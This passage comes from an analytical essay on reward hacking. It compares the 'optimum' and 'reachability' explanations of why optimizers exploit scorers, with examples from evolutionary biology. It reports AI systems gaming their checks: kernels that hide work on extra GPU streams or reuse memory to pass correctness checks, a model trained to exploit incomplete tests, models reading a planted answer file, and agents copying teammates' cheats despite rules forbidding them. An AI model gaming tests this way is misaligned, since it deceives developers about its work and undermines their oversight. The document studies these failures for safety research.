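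Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't run a reinforcement learning algorithm themselves, so we can't tell from their experiment whether one would have found either bug. A comparison with older results would also have to account for reward clipping. Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to Atari often cut every reward down to a small fixed size, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not. An agent with clipped rewards would have had much less reason to prefer a bug that gives huge scores, even in the same game.

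Two other games in the paper help explain why optimizers share behaviours, although neither involves a clear exploit. In *Seaquest*, most runs learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until the submarine ran out of oxygen. Most long runs scored between about 900 and 1,450 points, but one reached 2,850, so the others had not reached the maximum. Optimizers can therefore share a behaviour because it is easy to find. In *Breakout*, the best run dug a hole through one side of the wall and bounced the ball behind it, much like the best strategies from reinforcement learning. Few settings of the evolution strategy produced even a reasonable player, so the strategy's high reward explains this agreement better than ease of search does.

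Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on language models. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Both methods then optimized the imitations, starting from the same kind of fine-tuned GPT-3 model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the larger model's reward changed according to

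best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall, but reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for the same gain or loss. Someone who compared the two at equal KL divergence could conclude that reinforcement learning over-optimizes less.

The difference mostly disappears at equal proxy reward, where reinforcement learning and best-of-n earn similar rewards from the larger model. Reinforcement learning at first earns less from the larger model than best-of-n does at the same proxy reward, but it later reaches a higher peak. Because the larger model's rewards can differ when the proxy rewards are equal, the two methods can't be producing exactly the same answers. But nobody sorted those answers by exploit, so the curves show how much each method over-optimized,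 not whether both exploited the same errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied algorithms that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these algorithms too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The same caution applies here, because methods can follow the same curve while exploiting quite different errors.

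The more recent *SpecBench* (2026) tracks a reward hacking gap at each step of the search for several coding agents and search strategies. The typical gap never closes, and the gap at the 90th percentile often grows as the search goes on. Stopping the search too soon therefore doesn't fully explain reward hacking in these tasks. Both explanations allow for this, and choosing between them would require knowing whether the agents' exploits become more alike.

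### GPU kernels

Reports of the GPU-kernel cases describe the exploits themselves. KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks in which a system must write a faster version of some machine learning code. The scorer compares the new kernel's output with the reference code's and times the kernel. In 2025, an evolutionary system and a reinforcement learning system each exploited evaluation code of this kind.

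The evolutionary one was Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models write and improve kernels. As *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports, outside analysts could not confirm the speedups, and the company then admitted its system had found a "memory exploit" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how such an exploit can work. KernelBench ran the reference code first, so a kernel that ran afterwards could pick up the reference's results. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a similar common exploit, in which a kernel does nothing and passes because memory is reused. Sakana's exploit was probably of this type.

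*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, training a model with GRPO and including earlier kernels and their speeds in each prompt. Of the model's 250 kernels, 82 moved work to extra streams, which are separate queues on the GPU. The timer measured only the main stream, so it could stop before the work was finished, which made the average speedup appear to be 18-fold. The paper reports three other exploits, one of which GitHub users detected.

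| Exploit | System | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the correctness check through memory | Sakana AI | Run the new kernel first or clear the memory |
| Move work to extra streams | CUDA-L1 | Wait for all streams before stopping the timer |
| Return an empty object that does the work only when the correctness check reads it | CUDA-L1 | Require a real, filled output before stopping the timer |
| Make the problem smaller | CUDA-L1 | Fix the sizes |
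| Return a saved result when a new input has the same memory address | CUDA-L1 | Forbid saved results and test with stricter tolerances |

By this standard the exploits differed, because each needs a different repair. The looser label "reusing a stored result" would cover both Sakana's exploit and the last one in the table, but CUDA-L1 reused its own earlier output, so running the new kernel before the reference would not have stopped it.

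This looks like weak evidence for reachability. If the five exploits in the table were the only ones and equally easy to find, a system that found one and a system that found four would share none 20 percent of the time. The two systems also used different language models, budgets and versions of the evaluation code. Some of CUDA-L1's exploits aren't unique to reinforcement learning, because agents in *SOL-ExecBench* also hid work from the timer and replayed saved results.

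The two kinds of system may have shared other exploits that come from flawed tasks. Some KernelBench tasks have an answer that doesn't depend on the input. One asks for the average of a softmax, whose n outputs always add up to 1, so the answer is always 1/n. A kernel can just return that constant, a shortcut that is extremely fast and easy for a language model to notice. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, tested a later evolutionary system from Sakana on 200 of the tasks. Its average speedup was 3.13-fold, but only 1.49-fold once they excluded the tasks with such problems. CUDA-L1's final average, after the repairs, was 3.12-fold over all 250 tasks. Some of that speedup could come from the same flaws, though the similar averages don't prove it.

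The teams would first have to agree on what counts as an exploit. Lange and colleagues list removing redundant operations as a form of cheating. Li and colleagues present a 64-fold speedup as a success because the model replaced a full matrix multiplication with a much simpler calculation that gives the same answer. This seems a real improvement, but returning 1/n also gives the right answer. The same pair of kernels could count as a shared exploit or a shared discovery, depending on how the teams define an exploit.

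Li and colleagues tested evolutionary search and reinforcement learning on the same benchmark. They ran evolutionary searches with four unchanged language models, the best of which reached an average speedup of 1.41-fold, compared with 2.41-fold for their model fine-tuned with plain GRPO. They do not report how many exploits each method produced. The missing comparison would run evolutionary search and GRPO against the original timer, from the same model and with the same number of trials, to show whether evolutionary search also comes to use extra streams.

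## The same dispute in evolutionary biology

Evolutionary biologists have long argued over whether to explain a trait as the best one available or as a result of the variation and history that led to it. They have also run the same search many times from the same starting point and compared the results, which the GPU-kernel teams have not done.

### Explaining an outcome without its history

In many animal species, about half of all newborns are male. R. A. Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. Suppose 100 males and 200 females have 300 children. The average male then has 3 children and the average female has 1.5, so parents who tend to have sons get more grandchildren, and the inherited tendency to have sons spreads. The advantage shrinks as the numbers even out.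 If males are the more common sex, parents who tend to have daughters get more grandchildren. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* notes that Fisher's full argument is about the resources parents put into each sex. If raising a son takes twice the resources of raising a daughter, the stable ratio is one son for every two daughters.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, used Fisher's argument to challenge the idea that explaining an event always means giving its actual causes. A causal history of today's sex ratio would cover past ratios and the events that changed them. Fisher left these out and showed that a population would end up near the same ratio from almost any starting point and along many different paths. Sober called this an *equilibrium explanation*. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, goes further and argues that many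 optimality models explain a trait without accurately representing its causes. One could reply that Fisher did name a cause, the extra grandchildren parents gain by having children of the rarer sex, and left out only the sequence of events.

An equilibrium explanation depends on conditions that can fail. Sober (2000) points out in *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* that Fisher's argument requires random mating and parents who differ in their mix of sons and daughters. Mating isn't random in some parasitic wasps, where brothers compete to mate with their own sisters, so extra sons add few grandchildren and mothers produce mostly daughters. If parents don't differ, selection can't change the ratio. Fisher had no evidence of particular genes for the sex ratio, and Sober doesn't think the explanation strictly needs such evidence, but some inherited variation must exist. The population must also have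 had enough time to approach the equilibrium.

History explains more when there are several stable outcomes, or when the population is still far from any of them. It also explains details that the equilibrium does not determine. For example, once the sexes are equally common, a mother who has only sons can expect as many grandchildren as one who has only daughters. Fisher's argument therefore explains the sex ratio in the population but not how sons and daughters are distributed among families.

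### The quarrel over adaptation

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused their colleagues of assuming that natural selection optimizes nearly everything about an organism. In their account, biologists divided an organism into separate traits and made up a story about the purpose of each. If a trait seemed imperfect, they explained the imperfection as a compromise between competing demands and treated it as an adaptation too.

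The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces between the arches under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. A dome on rounded arches always leaves such spaces, but the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces to hold them. Likewise, a trait can be useful today although it began as a by-product of something else. Gould later stressed that the paper denied only that natural selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms. Queller (1995) thought that other biologists had already answered the paper's arguments, and attributed its lasting appeal to its rhetoric.

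In one of their examples, Gould and Lewontin accept that a trait is adaptive but still find the adaptive explanation incomplete. *Cerion*, a land snail, usually has a white, thick, squat shell on windy coasts. The shell can become white in two ways, thick in two and squat in three, and all twelve combinations exist in the Bahamas. The advantages of such a shell explain why coastal snails have one, but not why the combination differs between islands.

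Parker and Maynard Smith (1990), in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology*, replied that optimality models aren't meant to prove that organisms are optimal. A modeller assumes that selection has maximized some quantity under stated constraints, then compares the prediction with real animals to find out whether she has understood those constraints. Parker's earlier work on dung flies is a good example. The longer a male copulates, the more eggs he fertilizes, but each extra minute adds less and delays his next mating. If g(t) is the share of eggs he fertilizes in time t, and s is the time he spends finding and guarding a female, his best choice is the t that maximizes

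g(t) / (t + s).

The model predicted 41 minutes, and the flies took about 36. A modeller would take the difference to mean that the model lacked a cost or constraint, and would add one to the next version.

Gould and Lewontin had complained about exactly this habit of replacing each failed story with another. The reply is fair when the revised model makes a numerical prediction that could also fail. But a model that assumes optimality in order to study constraints can't also provide much evidence that evolution usually reaches the optimum.

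In *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) proposed a way to test that larger claim. They distinguished the view that selection was an important cause of a trait from the much stronger view that selection alone is enough to explain it. If the stronger view is right, a model that includes only selection must predict the trait accurately. Adaptationism, as they define it, is true only if such models succeed for most traits. Gould and Lewontin's opponents could easily defend the weaker view while seeming to defend the stronger one.

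### Replaying evolution

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He doubted "that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again", even after a million replays. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) explain in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould described two different experiments. In one, life restarts from identical conditions, and any difference comes from chance. In the other, someone changes a small detail at the start to test how much the outcome depends on it.

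The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris answered with examples of convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, and pitcher plants that trap insects evolved in several unrelated groups. He concluded that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". This is an equilibrium explanation for much of life, since in his view the details of the route hardly matter.

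A list of convergences can't show how likely convergence is, because nobody knows how many lineages faced the same conditions without evolving the trait. Blount, Lenski and Losos point out that one could make an equally long list of traits that evolved once, such as those of elephants and chameleons. Whether two species count as convergent also depends on how broadly one describes the trait. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but woodpeckers hammer with their beaks and pull the grubs out with their tongues, while the aye-aye gnaws with its teeth and pulls them out with a long finger.

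Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, describes a more systematic count by Geerat Vermeij. Of 78 major innovations, 55 had evolved more than once. The other 23 were much older on average, so evidence that they also evolved more than once may have disappeared. A study of bryozoans, small animals that live in colonies, found that history can affect when an innovation evolves more than whether it does. Two innovations depended on the earlier evolution of certain spines and took another 22 and 33 million years to appear, but each then evolved several times.

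Closely related species converge more often than distantly related ones. This weakens convergence as evidence for Conway Morris's view, because close relatives share genes and ways of developing that make some changes easier than others. Their similar solutions may come from their common history as well as from their similar environments.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 of them, covering 17 species. Most of the experiments let identical populations evolve under identical conditions. Fitness, measured by how well organisms compete and reproduce, usually changed in similar ways. The populations differed more in their underlying traits, and most in their genes.

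### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

The longest of these experiments began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, his laboratory transfers 1 percent of each population to fresh medium with a little glucose, and the bacteria double between six and seven times before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, or about every 75 days, the laboratory freezes samples that it can later revive.

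All twelve populations became much fitter than their ancestor, with faster growth and larger cells. Many of the same genes mutated in different populations, though rarely at the same position. Two examples are *pykF*, which the cell needs to break down sugar, and *nadR*, which helps control production of a molecule used throughout its metabolism. The exact mutations in these genes differ enough that researchers can use them to tell the populations apart.

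The populations lost the ability to grow on ribose, a sugar that their medium doesn't contain. The loss brought a small advantage, and the mutations responsible also arise unusually often, so selection and the supply of mutations both contributed to this parallel change.

Although the populations had similar fitness on glucose after 2,000 generations, their changes in fitness varied a hundred times as much on maltose and lactose. Researchers then took a clone from each population, used it to start three new populations and let them evolve on maltose for 1,000 generations. The new populations' fitness differed widely at first but quickly converged, so selection could erase the effects of evolving separately for a fairly short time, at least on fitness.

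One population later evolved the ability to take in citrate when oxygen is present, which none of the others had done. *E. coli* can process citrate inside the cell but normally can't take it in under these conditions. The medium has always contained about 12 citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. Blount traces the large amount of citrate to a recipe from around 1950 that later laboratories never adjusted.

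In January 2003, one flask became unusually cloudy. The laboratory suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from a frozen sample, but the new flask also turned cloudy. Tests showed that the bacteria were growing on citrate, and their *pykF* and *nadR* mutations confirmed which population they came from. The first weak citrate users had appeared shortly before generation 31,500. Stronger ones took over after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold. By 2018, after more than 65,000 generations, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability.

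Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested two explanations for how bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate. Either it needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or other mutations had to come first. Revived bacteria from every period should have been equally likely to evolve the ability again if the first explanation was right, whereas those from later periods should have been more likely to if the second was.

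The team restarted the population from 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or another 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. The ancestral result alone implies that the rate of gaining citrate use is below about one in 2.8 trillion cells, with 95 percent confidence.

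Genome sequencing later showed how the ability arose. A duplicated stretch of DNA placed a normally silent gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Further copies strengthened the ability.

Citrate use faced other obstacles besides the rarity of the mutation. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that it would have been slightly beneficial in the ancestor, but that rivals with better mutations for using glucose would have outcompeted any early citrate users. Some of those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly beneficial again, when competition had eased enough for citrate users to survive and improve.

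A defender of equilibrium explanations can say that the other eleven populations only need more time. Other researchers have obtained citrate users through prolonged, intense selection, which supports this reply. But a biologist who predicted the populations' traits from the best use of the available food would have been wrong about all twelve for 30,000 generations and about eleven of them for at least twice that long.

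### The arrival of the frequent

The citrate users evolved late, but in other cases a fitter form may never compete because a more common one has already taken over. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, studied this in simulations of RNA, a molecule whose sequence, written in four letters, determines the shape it folds into. Many sequences fold into the same shape, but some shapes have far more sequences than others. Ard Louis later worked on a similar bias in neural networks with random weights.

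Suppose a population of N molecules, each L letters long, all have the same shape. If each letter mutates with probability μ per generation, there are about N·L·μ new mutations per generation. If a fraction φ of them produce a particular new shape, the median time until it first appears is about

ln 2 / (N·L·μ·φ).

The formula is accurate when the population contains many different sequences. When nearly all the molecules are identical, discovery takes longer, but the time is still inversely proportional to φ.

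There are about a trillion sequences of 20 letters but only 11,219 shapes. In one simulation, the population found the most frequent new shapes in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42 percent of the shapes that single mutations could produce from its starting shape had still not appeared. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take more than ten trillion generations.

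They then simulated a contest between two shapes that were both fitter than the original. Mutations produced one shape 6.7 percent of the time and the other 0.15 percent. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was considerably fitter.

Most new mutants, even useful ones, die out by chance. A mutant with a small advantage s takes over with a probability of about 2s, so a shape produces successful mutants at a rate roughly proportional to φ·s. Since the common shape arises about 45 times as often, the rare one would need about 45 times the common shape's advantage to be more likely to take over. It can need an even larger advantage, because in populations with few mutations the common shape tends to arise repeatedly in quick succession. No single mutation leads from the common shape to the rare one, so the rare shape can't easily replace the common one later.

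The rare shape is also at a disadvantage when mutation rates are high, because fewer neighboring sequences fold the same way and more of its offspring lose the shape. An evolution strategy that averages over noisy copies can favor a broad peak over a higher, narrower one for much the same reason.

*Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that randomly sampling sequences, without selection, predicts well how often different RNA structures occur in nature. This fits the idea that evolution often arrives at a common structure that works well enough. It doesn't prove that better structures were available, because the comparison measures the structures' frequency, not their fitness.

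### What carries over to designed optimizers

The product φ·s is closely related to exposure, the measure that Lyu and colleagues tested, because both multiply how often the search produces a candidate by how much the candidate gains. The match is closer for the version of exposure that subtracts the average acceptance rate, since s is also an advantage over the rest of the population.

Sober's conditions also apply to exploits. A shared exploit has a good equilibrium explanation if most starting models and most searches would lead to it, and researchers can test this by varying both. When several optimizers start from the same pretrained model, their shared exploits are like similar traits in closely related species.

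Saved copies of a model correspond to the frozen samples. A developer could restart training many times from each copy, with the same number of steps each time, and record how often an exploit appears. If only the later copies lead to it, something the model learned before they were saved probably made the exploit reachable, and she could look for what changed.

The biggest difference is that evolution has no fixed reward. In Fisher's argument, the value of a son depends on how many sons other parents have. Another of Lenski's populations split into two types before generation 6,000. One grows faster on glucose, and the other survives better when the glucose runs out, partly by feeding on dead cells of the first. Each has an advantage when it is rare, so which type does better depends on how common each is, even though the medium never changes.

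A fixed scorer gives an answer the same reward regardless of which other answers the optimizer tries. GRPO calculates an answer's advantage relative to the rest of its group, but this doesn't change how the rewards rank the answers. The reward maximum is therefore better defined than the "best available" trait often is in biology, so the optimum explanation avoids one of adaptationism's problems. The explanation loses this benefit if developers change the scorer during training, for example by banning each exploit they find.

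Designed optimizers can also make moves that evolution can't. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and the intermediate steps towards a complex trait usually have to survive competition. A search that uses a language model to write its changes, as AlphaEvolve does, can skip those steps.

How much an early success can block a better exploit depends on what the optimizer keeps from earlier attempts. Under GRPO, as in the RNA simulations, a common form can take over before a rarer one appears. Best-of-n starts afresh for every question, so a rare exploit doesn't become harder to find, however many earlier attempts missed it.

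## What each explanation predicts for optimizers not yet invented

The two explanations differ in how many details a forecaster needs to know about an optimizer, such as whether it keeps anything from its earlier attempts. A forecaster can look these details up for GRPO or best-of-n, but not for an optimizer that nobody has built.

Supporters of the optimum explanation can predict that a new optimizer will exploit only by assuming that its score, the average proxy reward, will be higher than any intended behaviour could earn. Nobody knows the score until the optimizer has run. If it is that high, the lower bound on exploit use guarantees that the optimizer exploits at least some of the time, but supporters of the reachability explanation accept that arithmetic too. To predict which exploit the optimizer will use, supporters of the optimum explanation also have to assume a score so close to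 the maximum that the second-best exploit couldn't account for it.

A forecaster who relies on reachability has to know which candidates a new optimizer will propose, how it will vary them, and which behaviours its starting point makes more likely. Without this information, she can predict almost nothing about which exploits that optimizer will find. She can still predict that optimizers with similar searches and starting models will share more exploits than dissimilar ones.

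The reachability explanation can become impossible to disprove, because once an optimizer has found an exploit, anyone can say that the exploit must have been easy to reach. The claim can be tested only if someone measures beforehand how easy the exploit is to reach, as Lyu and colleagues did. In the nine later runs where they correctly predicted the first exploit, it also began within a range of steps that they had recorded in advance. The reachability explanation is therefore weaker than the optimum explanation for an optimizer not yet invented, but it can be more precise once someone can sample from the starting model.

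### How few independent cases there are

A forecaster could also ignore both explanations and argue by induction. Many different optimizers have exploited their scorers, so the next one probably will too. The strength of this argument depends on how many of the known cases are independent.

If n cases have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

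independent ones. Twenty optimizers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.9, and no number of further optimizers would bring the total above 2. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for someone with no other information, 20 exploiting optimizers out of 20 give a 95 percent chance that the next one exploits. Two out of two give only 75 percent. Nobody has measured the correlation between real optimizers, so these numbers only illustrate how much it matters.

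A count of runs can overstate the number of independent cases. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exposure predicted the first exploit in 18 of the main and two-pattern runs, but those runs started from only nine fine-tuned models, all derived from the same pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Some cases don't involve language models. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained agents with three different reinforcement learning algorithms, each on a separate simulated task with a faulty reward. A car rewarded for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. These cases support the claim that quite different optimizers find some exploit,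 but they can't show that the optimizers find the same one, because each algorithm had its own task.

The induction is reasonable for a new optimizer that starts from the same pretrained models as the old ones, since it will inherit whatever made them alike, but much weaker for one that doesn't. The published record probably also overstates how often optimizers exploit, because strange exploits are more interesting to report than runs in which nothing went wrong.

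### Retargetability instead of optimality

Alex Turner's earlier theorems assumed optimal agents. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker assumption, *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing an agent's goal can change what it ends up doing.

In their first example, Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders and a fruit is the best in the other four. An agent that maximizes value therefore avoids the ghost under most orders. An agent that minimizes value does too, because a fruit is also the worst outcome in four of the six orders.

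In general, let θ be the agent's setting, such as a list of rewards, and let p(X | θ) be the chance that it brings about an outcome in the set X. The agent is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ of the rewards such that

p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ).

Suppose n rearrangements each turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B, and never produce the same setting twice. Each setting that favours A then yields n settings that favour B, with none counted twice, so at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. The result applies to agents that choose at random among good enough outcomes, and to agents that draw k outcomes uniformly and keep the best.

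Turner and Tadepalli's theory doesn't cover an agent that always picks the same outcome or can't find the alternatives. They discuss DQN, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rearranging the rewards for items elsewhere can't make it leave, because it never experiences those rewards. They expect Go-Explore to be highly retargetable because it explores much better. Their theory doesn't assume optimality, but it still depends on what the agent can reach.

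To apply the theorem to exploits, let A be the intended behaviours, B the exploits and θ the scorer. If B contains many copies of A, most rearranged scorers would lead a retargetable optimizer to an exploit. But "most" counts every rearrangement equally, including scorers that reward total failure, whereas a designer picks a scorer because it usually rewards good work. To apply the result to real scorers, one would have to define a set that a designer might plausibly have built, and show that these scorers are about as likely to reward one wrong behaviour by mistake as another. Language-model judges seem unlikely to meet this condition, because they accept certain strings often and others almost never.

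One would also have to show that the optimizer's output changes with the reward's errors. The earlier example had a common exploit (reward 0.9, one output in 1,000) and a rare one (reward 1.0, one in a billion). Best-of-n with 10,000 draws would return the common exploit almost every time, even if the designer swapped the two rewards. With several billion draws, it would return whichever exploit had the higher reward. Retargetability is therefore a measurable property of an optimizer together with its starting model and budget.

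### Five hypothetical optimizers

Suppose five new optimizers face that same scorer, which gives the intended behaviour 0.8. The first is a planner that examines nearly every course of action, and the second learns without human data. The third favours candidates that still score well after small changes, and the fourth reasons about how its scorer works. The fifth is a quantilizer, which samples from the highest-scoring part of a distribution its designers trust.

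| Optimizer | Prediction of the optimum explanation | Prediction of the reachability explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exhaustive planner | Rare exploit | Rare exploit, unless the planner discards it early or its model of the environment lacks it |
| Learner with no human data | Rare exploit | An exploit that random behaviour soon produces, perhaps one that language models seldom try |
| Search that rewards robustness | Rare exploit if it survives small changes, otherwise the best one that does | The first sturdy exploit that the search comes across |
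| System that reasons about its scorer | Rare exploit | An exploit that it can work out from what it knows about the scorer |
| Quantilizer | Rare exploit, but only when sampling from a tiny top fraction | Each exploit at no more than a fixed multiple of its rate in the trusted distribution |

The two explanations make nearly the same predictions about the planner, because an optimizer that examines every sequence of moves can reach any exploit. However, no real planner will examine every sequence in a long task. Five possible moves and 1,000 steps, for example, give about 10⁶⁹⁹ sequences. A planner can safely merge sequences that lead to the same state, but it may also have to discard unpromising ones, and then it can miss an exploit that starts with a loss. It also plans with a model of the environment, so it cannot reach a bug that exists in the game but not in the model.

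For the learner with no human data, "common" and "rare" no longer mean what they did earlier, because those rates came from a pretrained model. If the learner starts by choosing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, it writes a lone "{" and stops about once in 2.5 billion attempts. If "Thought process:" takes three tokens, it writes that and stops about once in 6 × 10¹⁸ attempts. The shorter exploit is about 2.5 billion times more likely, but still too rare to expect in an ordinary training run. Any bias in the network itself would remain, and it might also favour simple exploits.

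A search that rewards robustness would probably still find exploits, but different ones. Suppose it tests each program on slightly altered inputs. A program that contains the expected answers to particular tests then fails, but one that exits with a success code before the tests run still passes. The optimum explanation also predicts this if we treat the average score over the altered inputs as the reward. The two explanations make different predictions only when several exploits survive the altered inputs and the highest-scoring one is hard to find.

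### A system that reasons about its scorer

A system that understands its scorer might construct an exploit it has never sampled. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, a study from June 2026, tracked how this understanding develops. The researchers used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with incomplete tests. The model could cheat by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by ending the program early, or by changing a test configuration file. During training, they showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and, if it was wrong, how it got past them.

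The model became able to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict whether an answer would pass the tests at about step 47, and to explain exploits at about step 103. Sustained hacking, meaning at least 25 percent of answers at two checks in a row, began only at about step 164. The order alone doesn't prove that understanding caused the hacking, since both could grow with training. When the researchers removed the directions in the model's internal activity that matched the three abilities, hacking fell by 26 percentage points and coding accuracy fell only from 61 to 59 percent, although ordinary failures also became more common.

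They then copied the model at about step 180, when it hacked 40 percent of the time, and continued training the copies with different rewards. In three copies they fixed two of the exploits and left one. Sixty steps later, the remaining exploit made up 85 to 91 percent of all hacks in each copy. This is retargeting in the sense of Turner and Tadepalli, and it fits the optimum explanation well. But the model had already found all three exploits or was close to finding them, so the experiment shows little about exploits that are hard to find.

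Another copy trained on a correct reward for 80 steps, and its hacking fell to 3 percent. When the faulty reward returned, sustained hacking resumed in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. That comparison overstates the role of understanding, because a model that hacks 3 percent of the time already gives GRPO plenty of hacks to reinforce. A fairer comparison would be with a model that hacks equally often but can't explain the exploits.

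Language models can also look for exploits without any training on the scorer. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text games with access to a simulated file system that contained planted exploits. In one experiment, the models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. A file held the secret word from the start. Three models used the file. They often took several games to do so for the first time, then almost always did it again. Two other models never used it in this setting. The reward for finding the word didn't change between games, so the delay must have come from the search or from the models' willingness to cheat.

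Roth and colleagues also varied how well they hid the file. The hack rate fell steadily as they put it deeper among other folders and finally encrypted it, even though opening files used no turns in the game. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to find it. This is good evidence for reachability, but a model may take a prompt that mentions the file as permission to read it, so the first step, from "told" to "not told", changes more than how hard the file is to reach.

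Making the puzzle harder by allowing fewer guesses had the opposite effect, and most models hacked more. This is consistent with the optimum explanation, because an honest player then wins less often, which makes the file worth more.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, a quantilizer ranks the actions in some distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent. The distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. If D(a) is the chance of action a in that distribution and q is the top fraction, the quantilizer chooses a with probability

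Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

The expected cost of relying on it is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of relying on the distribution itself.

In the running example, the starting model can serve as the trusted distribution. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10 percent then uses the common exploit 1 percent of the time. One that samples from the top 1 percent uses it 10 percent of the time, and one that samples from the top 0.1 percent uses it almost always. To use the rare exploit as reliably, a quantilizer would have to sample from the top billionth. Its safety depends on setting q, the fraction it samples from, well above the rate of any harmful exploit, and a designer may not know that rate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a quantilizing agent could adapt its own threshold.

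Best-of-n has the same difficulty. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the number of draws at which the true reward peaks. Finding that number requires some access to the true reward.

Carey compared the three reinforcement learning agents that had exploited their rewards with quantilizers, which were trained on the higher-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers did better on the intended goal in all three tasks. But only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation of the human players, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Limiting the search prevented the worst exploits here but often gave no benefit over not optimizing.

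The bound also weakens when a quantilizer acts many times. If it samples each of ten moves separately from the top 10 percent, it can make a particular ten-move exploit up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the separate worry that a quantilizer has no special reason to build new agents that quantilize. In 2015, MIRI had considered the related objection that an agent content with good enough results might build a maximizer to get them. It answered that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That condition might not hold if the distribution comes from AI developers.

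### Optimizers made of many agents

A team of agents can be an optimizer even if no agent's weights change. Agents propose solutions, a test accepts or rejects them, and other agents copy what they see in a shared record. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied such teams in 17 preregistered experiments. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass, and their instructions forbade cheating.

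Agents from one OpenAI model cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94 percent cheated after the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when it showed only honest work. The faulty test accepted cheating in both cases, so the reward maximum can't explain the difference. In a large team, only one agent needs to discover the cheat. If each agent independently had a 7 percent chance of cheating, at least one agent in a team of 16 would cheat 69 percent of the time.

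The record might spread cheating by showing a method or by suggesting that cheating is allowed. Vaid found some evidence for both. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 to 12 out of 60. When agents saw no cheat but read that code passing the visible tests is accepted, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A supporter of the optimum explanation could fairly say that these agents pursued the reward once they knew what earned it.

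That reply doesn't work when the record shows a cheat as a failure. Vaid had an AI reviewer judge the submissions, and the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

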